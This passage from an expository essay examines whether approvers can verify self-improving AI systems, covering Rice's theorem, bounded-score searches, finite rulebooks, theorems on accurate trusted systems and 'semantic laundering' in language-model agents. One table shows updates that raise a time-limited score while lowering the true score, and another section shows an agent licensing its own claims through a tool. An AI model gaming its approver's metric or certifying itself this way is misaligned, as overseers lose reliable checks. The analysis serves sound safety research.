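The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another. It also proves Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a property that depends only on their behaviour and others lack it, no program that always halts can correctly decide which programs have it. For any proposed checker, there is a program that runs the checker on itself and then behaves in whichever way makes the verdict wrong.

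For a fixed p, "improves on p" is a property of this kind, so Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. They call the ingredients of their proofs classical. They have also checked this theorem in Lean, along with two about searching for improvements.

### Searching, flipping coins and keeping the approver secret

Moser and colleagues prove that no halting program can search every list of proposals and return an improvement whenever the list contains one, even if the program can read the code that generates the list. They present this result as going beyond Rice's theorem, because searching for one improvement looks easier than classifying every candidate.

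Searching for an improvement is no easier, and this follows from their first theorem. For any q, we can write a generator that proposes only q, over and over. A searcher that was always right would return q exactly when q was an improvement, so it would give us the approver that the first theorem rules out.

Letting the approver flip coins doesn't help, even if it only has to give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. If it halts on every sequence of flips, it has only finitely many possible runs for a given pair of programs. A deterministic program could go through all of them and return the more likely verdict, which would always be right. Keeping the approver secret may stop an adversary from constructing q, but q still exists.

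### Time limits restore a weaker guarantee

Suppose the designer limits the number of proposals, the time to generate each one and the time to run it. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can then run every proposal for T steps. The search always halts, and it finds an improvement in J_T whenever the list contains one within the limits.

With a time limit of T steps, the self-referential program is no longer a counterexample. It would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps, so it can't finish in time and its bounded score is 0. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids Rice's theorem in the same way, so its proof that self-improving systems can exist depends on a finite time limit.

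But a guarantee about the bounded score is not a guarantee about the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise the bounded score at every step while lowering the true score. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
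| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another that the previous version solved slowly. An approver that measures only the bounded score accepts all three updates. None of these programs refers to the approver, and nobody is trying to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the broken tasks.

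### What a finite rulebook leaves out

Rice's theorem rules out an approver that is right about every program, but it doesn't identify which verdicts cause the difficulty. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies rulebooks in which every entry must have a certificate that a program can check in finite time, though the search for a certificate may never end.

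For the rule "never open the safe", a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that break it, because the step at which a program opens the safe proves the violation. But no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that obey it. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Proving that this program obeys the rule would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. For the rule "answer every request eventually", no rulebook can cover either exactly the programs that obey it or exactly those that break it.

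Pérez-Acle also shows that a sound rulebook with a checker n bits long omits some safe program only slightly longer than n bits. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook contains no such certificate, so the program never opens the safe. Adding a rule to cover it produces a new rulebook, which omits another program.

Time limits make the question decidable, but a checker that is always right about a program's first T steps still needs roughly T steps for some programs, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox. Ordinary programs are much easier to check. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, a test of 128 steps caught every violation that Pérez-Acle could identify.

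### A program that an accurate system cannot classify

Anyone who believes that the rulebook is sound can see that the omitted program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this observation into a theorem about AI systems that may abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
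- A group of people *trusts* the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves it with a probability above zero.

No system can have all three. Suppose that a system A always halts, and that we ask it whether programs always halt. Let G be this program:

If A answers "always halts" about G, loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

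If A answered "always halts", G would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G always halts. People who trust A can use this argument to prove that G halts, but A can't give the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that may themselves fail to halt, to planning problems and to other properties of program behaviour.

They also consider *calibrated* systems, which may sometimes be wrong. If such a system ever answers "halts" about a program, the probability that it does so must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. The same applies to the answer "does not halt". For any calibrated system that always halts, they construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but about which the system never answers "halts". The program estimates how often the system answers "halts" about it, then loops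 forever if the estimate is above one half and halts otherwise.

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof shows that the system never gives the right answer on this program. They conclude that it must always abstain, but their definition also allows a calibrated system to answer "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time.

### What if the system may assume its own accuracy?

The people in this argument have proved "if A is accurate, then G halts". A can prove the same conditional. The people can conclude that G halts only because they also assume that A is accurate.

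Suppose we give A this assumption too, and A answers "always halts" whenever it finds a short enough proof. It will find the argument above and answer that G always halts. G will then loop, so the answer is wrong. The assumption was true only until A could use it. This is the computational form of the obstacle that prevents a consistent theory from proving its own soundness.

A new version of the system can safely assume that the *old* version was accurate, and it can then classify G correctly. But Panigrahy and Sharan point out that we can write another program that refers to the new version.

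The same limit applies to people. Imagine a program that waits until Friday for Alice's written verdict on it, then loops forever if she has written "always halts" and stops otherwise. Alice can't correctly write that the program always halts, but a friend who trusts her not to write anything false can. Likewise, a second AI system that assumes A is accurate can classify G. The friend and the second system can do this because the programs don't refer to them, and being human makes no difference.

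The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human reasoning surpasses every machine. A standard objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan make a weaker claim, and their theorem requires only that people trust the system, not that they trust their own reasoning.

### Can a system certify itself?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a collection of tasks, a way of scoring them and a resource budget. It then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no agent can certify its own general intelligence, and that self-improvement plans that rely on such a certificate are "ill-posed".

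Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about *every* agent, but an agent that asks only about itself needs just one correct answer, which the theorem allows. A program that always answers "yes" might give that answer, though the agent would still need a reason to believe it. If the agent has a resource budget and there are finitely many tasks of limited length, with known rational probabilities, a program can compute the agent's score by running it on every task within that budget. Moser and colleagues prove a result of this kind for agents that interact with an environment.

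In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safe system will still be safe after its next self-modification. No algorithm can answer this for every system, which Gumbau Mezquita recognises as Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status after an update.

But Gumbau Mezquita also concludes, too strongly, that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose "safe" means "always halts", and take an update rule that turns the program that always outputs n into one that always outputs n + 1. If we start from the program that always outputs 0, the behaviour changes at every step, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe, whatever the rule does to other programs.

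Neither paper adds much to Rice's theorem, but Pérez-Acle's results add more by showing which verdicts evidence can support, how small the omitted programs can be, and how long an exact check must take.

### When an agent's own outputs return as evidence

An agent can also end up endorsing itself without any self-referential program. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a language-model agent that consults a "risk expert" tool. The tool is another language model, but the software records its reply as an observation, like a sensor reading. They call this *semantic laundering*, because a guess gains the status of an observation without any new evidence.

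Their "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing" makes three assumptions about the software:

- It treats the agent's outputs and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
- It counts every tool's output as an observation.
- It lets generated claims influence which claims the agent may assert.

In the proof, an agent makes a claim and sends it to the expert tool. The software records the tool's reply as an observation, which helps determine whether the agent may assert the original claim. Romanchuk and Bondar infer that circular justification is inevitable, however good the models are.

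This theorem is about missing type labels and uses no diagonal argument. Its second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves say that software can prevent the problem by labelling generated text and excluding it from the observations.

Such consultation is not always circular. If the two models tend to make different mistakes, their agreement is some evidence, as it is with two human reviewers. The software can keep this evidence by recording "the tool reported a high risk" instead of "the risk is high". But an agent that infers A from its own report of A is still using release, and a label on that report shows where it came from, not whether it is right.

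### Approvers that sometimes abstain

All these theorems allow an approver that never accepts a bad program but sometimes fails to approve a good one. An approver that rejects everything is a trivial example. A more useful one works like Amin's gate, but requires a proof that the update is an improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after finding such a proof.

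An approver of this kind is sound if its proof system is sound, but it still misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every update that has a proof, but Moser and colleagues show that no program can list exactly the true improvements.

It may not matter if an approver misses some improvements. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that an approver *must* accept from those it *may* accept. An approver that always halts can meet all its obligations if some decidable set contains every program it must accept and none it must reject. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, similarly admits only programs it can prove safe, and so rejects some safe ones.

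An approver can also do better by abstaining than by guessing. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares gates that verify changes with gates that classify them and sometimes err. When the permitted risk shrinks over a long series of changes, the classifiers are far less useful than the verifiers.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, addresses an earlier argument that computability theory makes it impossible to ensure the safety of superintelligent AI. It points out that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on safety. For the railway machine, engineers don't need an approver that recognises every safe signalling program. If the approver can't verify a particular program, they can often write another that does the same job and that it can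 verify.
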